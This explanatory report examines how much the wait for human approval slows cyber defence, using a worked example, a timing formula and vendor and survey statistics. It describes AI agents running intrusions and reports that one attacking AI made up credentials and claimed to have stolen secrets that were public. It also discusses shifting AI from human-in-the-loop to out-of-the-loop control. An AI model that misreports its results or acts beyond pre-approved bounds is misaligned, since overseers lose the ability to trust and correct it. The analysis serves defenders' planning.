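# Human approval latency against machine-speed attacks

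## What is approval latency, and where does it fall in a defender's response?

Approval latency is the time between when someone proposes a defensive action and when an authorized person permits it. In computer security the action is usually small and technical, such as cutting a laptop off from the network, disabling a user's account, or blocking traffic from an address. Organizations require approval because these actions can harm them, and someone has to be accountable for the harm. Isolating the wrong server, for example, may halt a company's payroll or production line. During the wait, any attacker keeps working. The same delay occurs wherever one person sees a threat and another holds the authority to act on it, as when police need a judge's order or a soldier needs a commander's.

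Much of the process around the decision is already automated. *BlueSTAR* (Boboila, Cadet and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual arrangement in a large organization. Security information and event management (SIEM) software collects logs from across the network and raises alerts when they match a library of rules. Human analysts then judge which alerts are real and choose the remedy, and security orchestration, automation and response (SOAR) software carries out scripted countermeasures. Approval is one part of the analysts' work, and many accounts of slow defence don't distinguish it from the rest.

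### One alert, four stages

It helps to divide a response into detection (D), triage (U), approval (A) and execution (E), and to follow an invented alert through them.

At 02:00 an attacker logs in to a company's network with an accounts clerk's stolen password. At 02:10 the monitoring software raises an alert because the clerk's laptop has started querying the company's directory for a list of every machine. Those ten minutes are the detection time. The night analyst then begins triage, which means working out whether an alert is real, how serious it is and what to do. The analyst finds that the clerk has never run such a query, and by 02:25 has concluded that the intrusion is real and that the company should isolate the laptop. Under company rules only the duty manager can approve isolation, so the analyst phones the manager, who asks two questions and agrees at 02:30. The approval latency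 is therefore five minutes. The analyst gives the command, and the laptop is disconnected from the network at 02:31.

Every minute between proposal and permission counts as A, even if the manager spends it repeating the triage from the logs, because the attacker gains that time either way. Execution may also take longer than the one minute used here. *Retrieval-Augmented LLMs for Security Incident Analysis* (2026) allows several minutes for some defensive actions, and the automated defender that Boboila and colleagues built has to wait for its next round of monitoring data to determine whether an action worked.

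Isolating the laptop is containment, which stops an attack from spreading but does not remove the attacker's way back in. Boboila and colleagues give the example of a network's main administrator account, whose password is stored in service settings, scheduled tasks and saved sessions across the network. Nobody can reliably list those places during an attack, so the defender cannot safely reset the password and can only restrict the account and keep it restricted.

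Dwell time is the time an attacker spends inside a system before the defender detects the intrusion. It equals D if the attack starts with the first login. Breakout time runs from the attacker's first access to the first move onto another machine, a step called lateral movement. Breakout is a natural deadline for containment, since one compromised laptop is much easier to deal with than a compromised laptop and a file server. Boboila and colleagues cite an average breakout time of 29 minutes.

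### Degrees of human involvement

The duty manager in the example is a human in the loop because the laptop stays connected until a person approves isolating it. With a human on the loop, the software would isolate the laptop by itself while the manager watched and could stop or undo the action. This would reduce A to zero, but the manager could intervene only after the isolation had begun.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) describes a drift from the first arrangement to the second, and then to a third, out of the loop, in which the person only receives a summary afterwards. One cause is that people who supervise a system that is usually right tend to stop checking it. The other is that when a machine can act in seconds, an approval step becomes a bottleneck and organizations remove it.

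Ghanem proposes granting authority in advance. An accountable person sets an "action envelope", a class of actions that the machine may take at once, within stated bounds and with an audit afterwards. An action qualifies if the organization can reverse it soon enough to tolerate a mistake. Quarantining a computer that is sending data out of the company would typically qualify. Anything outside the envelope waits for approval, and if it cannot wait, the machine may not do it at all. A person still decides which actions to allow, but does so before the attack, so the decision doesn't delay the response.

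### The dispute

How much the wait matters is contested. A May 2026 opinion essay in The Cipher Brief, a national-security outlet, argues that in some cyber defence settings human review is "the step that ensures we lose". According to the essay, AI tools can cut the time a defender needs to notice and interpret an attack almost to nothing, but they can't shorten the time a person takes to decide. An adversary who lets machines run the whole cycle therefore works orders of magnitude faster than a defender who keeps a person at the decision step. In the essay's main example, a defender's tool finds a flaw in the defender's software, writes a patch and sends it to a reviewer, while the adversary's AI finds and weaponizes the same flaw in minutes.

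The argument is narrower than that phrase suggests. The essay argues that people should go on making most defence decisions, accepts that reviewers catch errors AI systems miss, and treats reversible actions differently from irreversible ones. Part of its complaint is that reviewers who cannot check what they approve add delay without adding safety. But it gives no figure for the delay. Its statistics cover how quickly attackers exploit newly disclosed flaws, and it says only that the review takes little time by human standards.

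*Retrieval-Augmented LLMs for Security Incident Analysis* makes a more empirical-sounding claim, that human decision-making and approval workflows "typically dominate total incident response time". It does so in passing, while discussing how fast language models can read logs. The claim also combines thinking (U) with approval (A), so it doesn't show which takes longer.

A related argument appears in writing on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people want. Paul Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (paulfchristiano, 2019) examines the premise that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans has an analogous one. That premise seems harder to maintain if an AI must keep consulting people. The post treats dependence on people as a weakness because an adversary could kill or manipulate them,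 not because consulting them takes time. In the replies, Wei Dai sees a "fundamental tension" between an AI's deference to its user's short-term preferences and its ability to compete, because users make mistakes and may fail to understand a subtle strategy. That objection would hold even if users answered instantly. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* does raise the problem of delay. It says that AIs can always ask humans for advice, but adds in a parenthesis that this might eventually be too slow to be viable.

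The opposing view is that most of the delay lies outside approval, chiefly in detecting the attack. *When to Invest in Security?* (Farhang and Grossklags, 2017) examined 1,795 breaches involving hacking or malicious software, drawn from a public database of breaches disclosed up to 2016. Of these, 150 had an exact discovery time. The mean for those 150 was about 198 days, and defenders discovered a third of them within 60 days. Four entries gave exact times for both discovery and the first data theft, and in all four the theft came first. In one case, attackers stole data after two days and defenders discovered the attack after fifteen. Faster approval could not have prevented these thefts, because nobody had yet proposed a response to approve.

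The figures are old and probably skew long, because they cover disclosed breaches, and an attack stopped within minutes seldom becomes one. An approval step could still decide the outcome of attacks that defenders notice quickly, which are the ones the Cipher Brief author has in mind.

### Time-based security and the pivotal window

To tell the two situations apart one needs a rule that compares the defender's clock with the attacker's. Winn Schwartau supplied one in the late 1990s under the name time-based security, the subject of Schwartau (1998), in *Time-based security explained*. Let P be the time for which a protective barrier holds, D the time to detect an attack on it and R the time to react. The system is secure if

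P > D + R.

A later magazine article by Schwartau applies the rule to a jewellery store. The window breaks at the first hammer blow, so P is zero. The alarm detects the break within a second. Calling the police, checking the call and sending a car take 20 seconds each, and the drive takes one to four minutes, so careful robbers allow themselves two minutes in all. With no protection, the store is exposed for the whole of D + R, here 121 seconds, and the owner must ask how much jewellery a thief can take in that time. For a computer network, Schwartau assumes 10 seconds to detect the problem, two minutes to notify someone, five minutes for that person to get to where they can act, and two minutes to fix it. The total is 9 minutes and 10 seconds, though Schwartau concedes that five minutes is optimistic for someone at lunch or on an aeroplane.

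This sum has no separate term for approval, but Schwartau clearly had it in mind. The article urges companies to write a "reaction matrix", a policy that tells an administrator who sees condition A to take reaction B and call management and the lawyers afterwards. Schwartau reports seeing companies come to a virtual halt during an attack because they had no such policy. The matrix also grants authority in advance, but to a person, whereas Ghanem would grant it to a machine. A company can therefore remove the wait for approval and still have a person judge every alert.

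Designers of physical security use a similar rule. *MIL-HDBK-1013/1A*, an American military handbook, advises that the total delay from a site's barriers should equal the guards' response time, with both measured from the first point where a sensor detects the intruder. A fence outside the sensors therefore does not count toward that total, however long it takes to climb.

Approval enters the rule once the reaction is split up. Write R as U + A + E, where E now means execution, and replace P with T, the time the attacker needs to reach whatever the defender most wants to prevent. With approval, the response arrives in time if T > D + U + A + E. Without approval, it arrives in time if T > D + U + E. Removing the approval step turns a late response into a timely one only when the second condition holds and the first fails:

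D + U + E < T ≤ D + U + A + E.

The pivotal window is the range of T that satisfies this condition, and its width is exactly A. Asking permission changes the outcome only within this window, since a faster attacker wins and a slower one loses whether or not the defender asks.

If the attacker in the example of the accounts clerk's laptop reaches a second machine at 02:29, T is 29 minutes. The response takes 10 + 15 + 5 + 1 = 31 minutes with the telephone call to the manager for approval, which is too late, and 26 minutes without it, which is in time. The table changes one number at a time.

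| Change to the example | T | Response without approval | Response with approval | Does approval decide? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29 min | 26 min | 31 min | Yes |
| Slower attacker | 3 h | 26 min | 31 min | No, both are in time |
| Faster attacker | 5 min | 26 min | 31 min | No, both are late |
| Detection takes 14 days | 29 min | 14 days 16 min | 14 days 21 min | No, both are late |
| Triage takes 1 min | 29 min | 12 min | 17 min | No, both are in time |
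| Manager answers after 8 h | 29 min | 26 min | 8 h 26 min | Yes |

The fifth row bears on the Cipher Brief argument. If software cuts detection and triage to a minute each, and A and E stay as they were, the window is no wider than before, even though approval now takes up five of the remaining eight minutes and looks like the whole problem. The window has moved from attackers who need 26 to 31 minutes to attackers who need 3 to 8. The defender now beats the 29-minute attacker with time to spare, even after waiting for the manager's permission. Whether approval has become more important depends on how many attackers fall in the new range. The last row shows a different danger. If nobody can reach the approver, the window stretches to eight hours, and many more attacks fall inside it.

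Execution can also be the slow stage. Farhang and Grossklags open with a co-pilot who hijacked his own airliner in February 2014 and flew it to Geneva. He announced the hijacking to ground control, so detection took almost no time. He landed at 6:02 a.m., but the Swiss Air Force did not operate before 8:00 on weekdays, so it could not have sent a fighter to escort him even with instant permission.

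The test assumes that the action works once the defender takes it. In one of Boboila and colleagues' trials, a purely rule-based defender repeatedly and quickly cut off an attacker's sessions, but the attack continued because the attacker kept returning with the same stolen credential.

The test also removes only approval, which real proposals to automate rarely do. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) reports a simulation with 73 attacks. When a human reviewed every alert, the defence contained 32 attacks, at a median of 28.7 minutes. Under the automatic policy, a language model isolated whatever it judged malicious with at least 80 per cent confidence, closed whatever it judged benign, and passed the rest to a person. The median fell to 8.9 minutes, but the defence contained only 17 attacks, and about 2 of its 16 actions a day contained something harmless. The policy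 had replaced human triage as well as approval, and some of the alerts that the model closed as benign were attacks.

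## How fast do attackers move once they are inside?

To apply the rule, a defender needs a value for T, the attacker's time. Security companies publish figures that look like T, ranging from 22 seconds to more than a year. They vary this much because each one measures a different part of an attack, and often a different kind of attack.

### Breakout in 29 minutes

CrowdStrike (2026), an American company that sells security software and monitoring, reports that the average breakout time for criminal intrusions in 2025 was 29 minutes. It says this is 65 per cent faster than in 2024, which implies a 2024 average of about 48 minutes. The fastest breakout took 27 seconds, and in one intrusion the attackers began copying data out within four minutes of getting in. Boboila and colleagues give the same average and fastest time, so their paper does not independently confirm CrowdStrike's average.

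The average leaves out intrusions by governments and, by definition, any intrusion in which the attacker never reached a second machine. If a defender cuts off an attacker after an hour, before any lateral movement, that attacker has no breakout time. Slow attackers are more likely to be cut off this way, so 29 minutes is probably less than a typical criminal would need if nobody interfered. Leaving out single-machine intrusions can also make attackers seem slower than they are, because a thief who finds everything worth taking on the first machine has no breakout time either, and may finish sooner than one who has to move.

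A bigger problem for judging the effect of approval is that an average hides the spread. In the example of the accounts clerk's laptop, the company needed 26 minutes to respond without approval and 31 minutes with it. Suppose that company faces ten intrusions. If all ten attackers break out at 29 minutes, the average is 29 minutes, and waiting for the duty manager's approval makes the company too late every time. If nine break out at 10 minutes and one at 200, the average is again 29 minutes, but approval makes no difference, because the company is too late for the nine and in time for the tenth either way. Approval affects the outcome only for attackers who break out between 26 and 31 minutes. CrowdStrike's announcement gives an average and a record, but no median or count of intrusions, so nobody can work out the share of such attackers from it.

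The 27-second record is even less useful for judging how much approval delays matter. Waiting for approval could change the outcome of a 27-second breakout only if the defender could detect, triage and execute a response in under 27 seconds, and the clerk's company took ten minutes on detection alone.

### Hand-off in 22 seconds

Some criminal groups specialize in getting into networks and pass the access to other groups, who carry out the extortion. The "hand-off" time is the time from the initial access until the second group also has access. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), which summarizes breach investigations by Google's Mandiant, reports a median hand-off time of 22 seconds in 2025, down from more than eight hours in 2022.

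Hand-offs between criminal groups became a thousand times faster partly because the groups changed how they work together. According to Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), groups used to sell access on underground markets, but now they increasingly work directly with a partner and install the partner's malware during the initial infection. The 22-second hand-off may therefore be little more than the time one program takes to install another.

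The second group does not have to start work as soon as the 22 seconds are up. Mandiant notes that these groups use the access "on their own timeline". Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* describes a 2025 case in which roughly 70 minutes passed between the infection and the second group's first hands-on activity. That group then destroyed the victim's backups and deployed ransomware, which makes files unusable until the victim pays. Seventy minutes is more than twice what the clerk's company needs, even with approval. But the company would have to treat the first alert as urgent, and that alert may concern only a fake browser update on one computer. Mandiant therefore advises defenders to give such routine malware alerts high priority. If an alert sits unread in a queue, the company loses time in triage, before anyone has asked for approval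 to act.

The hand-off pattern is also uncommon. Help Net Security reports that it appeared in 9 per cent of Mandiant's 2025 investigations, up from 4 per cent in 2022, so the widely quoted median describes fewer than one case in ten. The pattern is more relevant to ransomware, where an earlier compromise was the way in for 30 per cent of operations in 2025, double the previous year's share.

### Undetected for 14 days

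While the hand-off time fell sharply, the median dwell time Mandiant reported rose from 11 days in 2024 to 14 days in 2025. The median was 122 days both for espionage and for North Korean IT workers, who use false identities to get jobs at foreign companies. Intrusions involving BRICKSTORM, a program that gives attackers a hidden way back into network equipment, went undetected for 393 days on average.

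These attackers can still be fast in the sense that matters for T. A spy may reach the target mailbox on the first afternoon, then stay for months because every further week yields more mail. Ransomware groups have the opposite incentive because they must reveal themselves to collect a ransom. In 44 per cent of Mandiant's ransomware cases, the victim learned of the intrusion from the attacker. A short dwell time can therefore mean that the attacker finished quickly, so it is weak evidence of how alert the defender was.

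Mandiant attributes the rise from 11 to 14 days largely to the number of espionage and North Korean worker incidents it handled. Organizations that detected the intrusion themselves did so in about nine days, according to Help Net Security, while those that heard from an outsider learned of it after a median of 25.

A single intrusion could fit all three headline figures if the hand-off came after 22 seconds, the attacker reached a second machine after 29 minutes, and detection came after 14 days. The table shows the interval each figure measures.

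| Figure | Clock starts when | Clock stops when | Attacks covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 seconds (median) | One criminal group gets in | A second group has access | Hand-off cases, 9% of Mandiant's 2025 investigations |
| 29 minutes (average) | A criminal gets in | The criminal reaches a second machine | Criminal intrusions known to CrowdStrike that spread |
| 14 days (median) | An attacker gets in | The victim learns of it | Mandiant's 2025 investigations |
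| 122 days (median) | An attacker gets in | The victim learns of it | Espionage cases; separately, North Korean IT workers |

In the median Mandiant case, then, a five-minute wait for approval would be about 1/4,000 of the time before detection. That is strong evidence about the breaches Mandiant investigates, but its sample probably overrepresents long intrusions, because organizations seldom call in investigators for an intrusion they stopped within minutes. Farhang and Grossklags's public breaches skew long for much the same reason.

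Time to exploit, which is often quoted alongside these figures, measures how long after a patch appears attackers start using the flaw it fixes. Google's average was 63 days in 2018 and an estimated minus seven days in 2025, meaning that exploitation began, on average, a week before the patch. Like the statistics in the Cipher Brief essay, time to exploit shows how soon an attacker can get in, but not how long the defender has afterwards.

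### The vendors' interests

Both companies sell help against the attacks they measure. In CrowdStrike's announcement, its head of counter adversary operations says that security teams must be faster than the adversary to win, and the announcement ends by describing the platform's "automated protection". A short breakout time helps sell that product. This doesn't make the figure false, but it gives the company a reason to put a 27-second record in the same sentence as the average, where a hurried reader may mistake it for a typical case.

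The companies also explain the acceleration differently. CrowdStrike says breakout times fell "as AI accelerated attacks", but its announcement gives no evidence to separate the effect of AI from other causes, such as better stolen passwords or a change in which criminals it observed. Mandiant does not consider 2025 a year in which breaches resulted directly from AI, and attributes most successful intrusions to ordinary human and systemic failures. Mandiant's owner, Google, sells AI tools for defence and would benefit from blaming AI, so Mandiant's explanation deserves some extra weight.

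Mandiant's figures cannot confirm or refute the 29 minutes, because its hand-off and dwell times end at different events from the one that ends the 29 minutes. The fall from 48 minutes to 29 therefore rests on one company's data from its own cases in two successive years. The direction may well be right, but the figures are a weak measurement of T for attackers in general.

### Intrusions run by AI

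Case reports avoid some of these problems because they describe a particular attack from beginning to end. But companies tend to publish the striking cases, and the reports don't separate how little human work an attack needed from how little time it took.

In November 2025, the AI company Anthropic reported an espionage campaign against about thirty targets. According to Boboila and colleagues, an AI system did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, and human operators stepped in at four to six decision points. These figures show how much humans were involved but not how fast the attack moved. They do suggest that the attackers also kept people in the loop, so the attack had its own approval latency whenever the AI had to wait for an operator's decision. The operators had reason to keep checking the AI's work. *November cyber roundup: foreign and AI threats grow*, from the accountants' professional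 body ICAEW, notes Anthropic's admission that the AI made up usernames and passwords and claimed to have extracted secrets that were public.

Humans are less involved in the attacks of a group known as JadePuffer. Biometric Update's *Microsoft traces automated Azure destruction to compromised machine identities* reports that the security company Sysdig found that the group's malicious code contained reasoning in plain language and adjusted its retries after failures. Clubic's *Cette attaque pilotée par IA a ravagé un environnement Azure* describes a ransomware operation by the group in the summer of 2026 in which an AI agent ran almost the whole attack without continuous human intervention.

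Microsoft later reconstructed the timeline of an attack by the same group on a customer of Azure, its cloud computing service. The attacker used two stolen accounts meant for applications rather than employees. The attacker used one to map the victim's systems for about 15.5 hours, in more than 300 operations, or roughly one every three minutes, and the other to attempt more than 150 destructive or credential-stealing operations within 35 minutes. The worst of the destruction lasted about seven minutes, during which the attacker tried more than 100 times to delete storage accounts and mostly succeeded.

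Whether approval would have mattered here depends on which activity set off the alarm. A defender who noticed the mapping in its first few hours could have waited for a manager, even one who was asleep, and still acted before the deletions. A defender who noticed only the first deletion would have had seven minutes before the destruction ended. If triage had taken 15 minutes, as it did at the clerk's company, nobody would have proposed an action in time. If software had cut detection, triage and execution to a minute each, the defender could have acted after three minutes without approval, but only after eight with it, which would have been too late. At the attacker's average pace, acting without approval would have prevented the last four minutes of the destruction, or roughly 60 attempted deletions.

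The deletions also show a limit of treating T as a single deadline. The damage grew minute by minute, so a response halfway through would still have limited the loss. Some of the victim's data survived because locks and deletion protection that were already in place blocked part of the attack without anyone having to approve them at the time.

The shortest of these cases comes from a report Microsoft published on 5 November 2026. According to Infobae's *Una IA pasó de buscar claves expuestas a robar datos* (2026), an attack using AI agents took five minutes to go from searching for exposed credentials on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, to stealing data from the victim's Azure Key Vault, which stores passwords and other digital secrets. Microsoft presents this as one observed case, not an average. The report also describes failed requests followed by technical changes and successful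 new attempts, which Microsoft takes as a sign that the agents were adapting.

The victim had less than five minutes to respond, because the five minutes include the search of public code, before the attacker had access. In such an attack, waiting for approval changes the outcome only for a defender who is already very fast at everything else. The clerk's company would have lost before its first alert. The highly automated defender, who needs three minutes without approval and eight with it, might have won, but only without approval and only if the attacker spent more than three of the five minutes inside.

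Eurasia Review's *When Five Minutes Is Too Late* instead concludes from the same case that a service should refuse any request for information outside an account's assigned work, without waiting for someone to determine whether it is an attack. The information may be gone by the time an analyst starts investigating. In Schwartau's terms, this strengthens the barrier (P) and leaves the reaction time (R) unchanged. It would not help if the stolen account was authorized to read the secrets.

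Other AI-assisted intrusions took much longer. In October 2026 Microsoft reported on a China-aligned group that used ARTEX, a freely available program in which AI agents carry out security tests or attacks by themselves. According to Tom's Hardware's *China-aligned hackers deploy AI agents in massive ConnectWise supply chain attack*, some of the group's attacks reached privileged access, meaning an administrator's powers, less than three hours after the initial targeting. Three hours is enough time for the clerk's company, with or without the phone call, if it notices the attack. Another intrusion compromised about ten cloud accounts over 44 hours before anyone detected it, according to *Agentic AI and Sustained Cyberattacks*, a second-hand account. Detection can therefore still be the longest stage when the attacker is a machine. The intrusion at Hugging Face in July 2026, which a later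 section describes in detail, lasted a weekend.

In the China-aligned campaign, machine speed showed mainly in the number of attempts. The group tried to sign in to Microsoft accounts at more than 2,250 organizations. It also guessed passwords, failing up to 2,900 times a minute, and had not guessed one correctly after more than 151,000 failures. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Warns That China-Linked Hackers Unleash AI-Powered Cyberattacks on US Supply Chains* (2026) reports that most of the group's targeting attempts were unsuccessful. A high rate of attempts means more defenders face an attack, and it may overwhelm the people who triage alerts, but it doesn't by itself shorten T for any one defender.

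Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026) on 24 November 2026. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) quotes the agency as having observed "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. None of the weaknesses involved was new, but the AI tools were faster, cheaper and more exhaustive in their searches than people working without them. The NCSC, a government agency with no product to sell, agrees with the vendors about the direction of change but gives no figure for speed. Counts of the tools don't measure speed either. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools* cites a security firm that found such software on 8,105 machines, but some of those users may be testing their own systems, as Eurasia Review points out about counts of this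 kind.

The NCSC also says that these tools are noisy and so easy to detect, at least until someone builds quieter ones. Ease of detection matters more for approval than speed does. An alarm in the first minute of a three-hour attack leaves time for a phone call, and even in a five-minute attack, a call could decide the outcome if the alarm goes off within the first few seconds. The agency recommends, among other measures, putting decoy credentials in places no legitimate user would go. A decoy raises an alarm when the agent touches it and uses up some of the agent's time, which both shortens D and lengthens T.

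It is less clear how the most capable AI systems would fare against defenders who are watching. In December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute reported that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had broken into its hardest simulated network in every completed run, while an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had failed every time. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards against cyber misuse for the test. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* (2026), the NCSC's deputy technology chief, Peter Haigh, warns that the results are no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team.

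## How long do defenders take, and how much of that is waiting for approval?

Most published figures for the defender's side of the rule measure the total time from an alert, or from something loosely called detection, until the defender has contained the attack. They include any wait for approval but don't report it separately, so they give only an upper limit on how long approval takes.

### Who notices first

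Kutscher reports that organizations first detected the intrusion themselves in 52 per cent of Mandiant's 2025 investigations, up from 43 per cent in 2024. In the other 48 per cent, they first learned of it from outsiders, sometimes from the attacker. Both groups typically took more than a week to learn of the intrusion, so faster approval would rarely have changed the outcome.

The form of the first warning can also affect how long defenders take. *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026) reports a survey of security operations centres (SOCs), the teams that watch an organization's systems for attacks, by the SANS Institute, a training organization. Alerts from security software on individual machines trigger a response at 86 per cent of SOCs, and reports from users at 77 per cent. Software can act on an alert within seconds, but when an employee phones to say that a colleague's account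 is sending odd messages, a person usually has to work out what happened before anyone can propose a remedy.

### From detection to containment

*SANS 2025 Detection and Response Survey* (Lemon, 2025) comes closest to measuring the interval that matters here. It asked how quickly organizations typically respond to a confirmed threat, from initial detection to "scoping/containment". Three per cent of respondents said they respond within seconds, 40 per cent within minutes, 38 per cent within hours, 8 per cent within a day and 5 per cent after multiple days. The rest did not know.

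The end of that interval is vague. A team that had finished scoping (working out how far an intrusion has spread) but was still waiting for permission to isolate the machines could fairly count itself as having responded. Its answer would then leave out the wait for approval.

If the reported response times do include approval, approval can take no longer than the whole response. At the 43 per cent of organizations that respond within seconds or minutes, it therefore typically takes minutes at most. At the 38 per cent that need hours, approval could take anywhere from almost none of that time to almost all of it.

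The share answering "hours" rose from 33 per cent in 2024, while the share answering "seconds" fell from 8 per cent to 3. Lemon suggests that incidents have become more complex and that teams must validate and scope them before acting. If so, the extra time would be spent on triage, but respondents reported only their total time, so this can't be confirmed from the survey.

Automation does not seem to guarantee a response in seconds either. Thirteen per cent of organizations told Lemon that they had fully integrated automated response, about four times the share that typically respond in seconds. This may be because response time is measured from initial detection, and a program that acts instantly on confirmed threats still has to wait for a person or another system to confirm them.

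Other surveys measure response times less precisely or with less certainty. Greene (2026), in *SANS 2026 ITDR Report*, found that 68 per cent of organizations detect attacks on accounts and login credentials within 24 hours, but only 55 per cent contain them in that time. A slow investigation or an approver who is away for the weekend could explain much of this gap, but a five-minute phone call could not.

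Security MEA's *New Research Reveals Critical Gaps Between Detection and Containment* describes a CyberEdge Group survey in which 17 per cent of organizations said they can isolate a compromised workload, such as a server, in near real time. Just over half said it takes them hours, days or weeks. These are self-reported capabilities, not measured response times, and the article doesn't say what point the times are counted from. The article also recommends dividing networks into small, separate zones and quotes an executive of Illumio, which sells software for that purpose.

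*The Lean Security Team Index* (2026), from the security vendor AirMDR, surveyed 141 technology and security leaders at companies with 100 to 2,000 employees. Of these, 77 per cent said they triage new alerts within an hour. If triage alone took most of that hour, a 29-minute breakout would be complete before anyone had asked for approval.

Some figures include recovery time after an attack has been contained. The SANS Institute's *New SANS Report Warns of Rising Gap Between Fast Detection and Slow* (2025) reports on a survey of more than 330 industrial security professionals, whose organizations detected nearly half of incidents within 24 hours but often took weeks to recover. They spent those weeks repairing and restarting systems, which is a different problem from stopping an attacker in time.

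Many SOCs may not track the total. In Crowley's survey, the most commonly reported metric was the number of incidents handled, for the tenth year running, and 70 per cent cited it. Only about 150 of the 444 respondents completed the metrics section. Crowley argues that a count of incidents shows how busy a team is and that time from detection to containment would be more informative.

### Services that ask and services that act

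Managed detection and response companies monitor their clients' systems and respond to attacks for them. Their contracts provide something close to a natural experiment, because the same analysts may need permission to act from one client but not from another.

Sophos, a British security company, lets clients choose whether it consults them before acting. In "Collaborate" mode it does, while in "Authorize" mode it contains the attack and then informs the client. If Sophos published the median time to containment in each mode, the difference would be a first estimate of A. The estimate would be imperfect, because clients who insist on being asked may have more fragile systems, or incidents that take longer for other reasons.

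Sophos's published figures don't compare the two modes. Sophos (2025) advertised an average resolution time of 38 minutes without separating them. According to Security MEA's *Sophos’ Agentic SOC Compresses Threat Response to 89 Seconds*, the newer 89-second figure measures the time from the creation of a case to a fully automated response, and covers only cases that Sophos has authorized its AI to resolve. A Sophos product sheet calls the same 89 seconds "alert-to-automated-response" time, which would be a longer interval if the alert comes before the case.

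The 89-second and 38-minute figures cover different cases, so the difference between them does not measure approval time. AI closes 52 per cent of Sophos's cases without human intervention, and TechIntelPro reports that the company keeps an analyst involved in high-stakes decisions, where the business impact is large or the attacker does something new. The 89 seconds also leaves out human triage, which may account for most of the difference.

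ReliaQuest, an American company that sells an AI-based security platform, reports a larger contrast. It says that defenders using AI contain threats in four minutes on average, against 16 hours for manual response. It doesn't state when timing starts or ends for either figure, and another version of its announcement gives the manual figure as "up to 16 hours on average". Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Accelerates Attacker Breakout Time to Just Four Minutes* (2026) says the underlying report analyses customer incidents, so the figures are at least observations rather than survey answers.

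A year earlier, ReliaQuest had reported containment times of as little as three minutes with automation and 6.3 hours without. The manual figure then rose about two and a half times, to 16 hours, which seems more likely to reflect a change in the mix of incidents than slower work. As customers automate the simple cases, people are left with the difficult ones, and the manual average rises even if nobody works more slowly. The gap between 16 hours and four minutes would then partly reflect which incidents people handle. The rest of the gap combines triage, approval and manual execution.

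### Claims that approval is the slow part

*Retrieval-Augmented LLMs for Security Incident Analysis* (March 2026) says that human decisions and approval workflows typically dominate response time, but gives no figure or citation. The paper timed only the language models. In its simulated attack on a company network, even the slowest model analysed five minutes of activity in under two minutes. The paper lists the actions the defenders took in each period, such as disabling an account or revoking a certificate, but not how long they deliberated or waited for permission. The experiment therefore did not test the claim, though it may be true of some organizations.

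Two practitioners, Badlani and Bansal (2026), make a similar argument from experience in *Alert Fatigue Was the Old Problem. Decision Latency Is the New One*. They say that alerts often fire on time, but the response then stalls because a person has to decide what to do. Their "decision latency" runs from the alert to the execution of an authorized action, including triage, gathering context, escalation, approval and the action itself (U + A + E in the terms used here). They don't say how long any of these takes, and they urge security teams to start measuring the interval.

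The cited evidence points more toward triage than approval as the source of delay. One survey found that teams work across an average of 10.9 separate consoles. Another found an average of 2,992 alerts a day, of which 63 per cent went unaddressed, and an alert that nobody examines never reaches an approver. In a randomized trial by Microsoft with 167 analysts, those with AI assistance found up to 6.5 times as many real threats per minute of work. Microsoft was testing its own product, but a gain of that size suggests that analysts spend much of their response time investigating, which software can shorten without changing anyone's authority.

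One paper appears at first to have timed the whole cycle, approval included. Vallabhaneni, Cagwin and Wild (2026), in *SENTINEL-RL*, describe a system that spots suspicious logins, chooses a response and explains it to an analyst. Their abstract reports a median of 6.3 seconds for a cycle that ends with human approval. Their breakdown of the 100 trial runs, however, stops when the recommendation appears on the analyst's screen:

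| Stage | Median time |
|---|---|
| Raising the alert | 2.31 s |
| Extracting and analysing the relevant part of the network, choosing an action and checking the evidence | 0.24 s |
| Writing an explanation for the analyst | 3.78 s |
| Human approval | Not timed |

Even the 2.31 seconds in the first row depends on how fast the test sent logins. The alarm goes off after about 25 logins within ten seconds, and the test sent ten a second, so most of that time was spent reaching the threshold. An attacker who logged in once a minute would not set off the alarm.

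A person must click to approve before the system disconnects a machine. If that person took five minutes, like the duty manager in the earlier example, approval would make up 98 per cent of the response time. Approval also adds a delay that A doesn't include, because the system spends 60 per cent of the 6.3 seconds writing an explanation, mainly so that a person can review the recommendation. Without that step, it could act after about two and a half seconds.

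None of these surveys, company figures or papers measures approval time separately, so they don't show what share of the response it takes up. Measuring it would take only two timestamps, one when someone proposes the action and one when an authorized person answers. Vallabhaneni and colleagues designed their system to log the time of every step through to the human sign-off, so a company using it could calculate A from its own records.

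### Nights and weekends

Even a good median could hide long waits when nobody can reach the approver. Attackers seem to favour the hours when that is most likely. According to Sophos' *Managed Detection and Response Buyer's Guide* (2024), 91 per cent of the ransomware attacks its responders dealt with began outside 8 a.m. to 6 p.m., Monday to Friday, in the victim's time zone. Those hours make up only 50 of the week's 168, so about 70 per cent of attacks would begin outside them by chance. Part of the 21-point excess may come from the sample, since a victim is more likely to need emergency help with an attack that nobody was awake to stop. Sophos also sells round-the-clock monitoring, so it has an interest in the larger number.

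The SANS Institute's *SANS SOC Survey 2025* (2025) found that most SOCs operate around the clock, though some use rotating coverage or call people in as needed. Tech It Up ME (2025) puts the share operating around the clock at 82 per cent. But the analysts on duty at night may not have the authority to act. Crowley notes that organizations often hire an outside company to monitor during off-hours, or to do first-line triage and escalate to internal staff. The outside analyst may identify the attack within minutes and then have to wake an employee for permission to respond.

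Smaller companies have less after-hours coverage. Half of the respondents to AirMDR's survey had an outside provider that would respond at 2 a.m. on a Saturday. Some of the others may have their own night staff, but the teams surveyed had one to ten people, and 88 per cent of respondents said they were understaffed.

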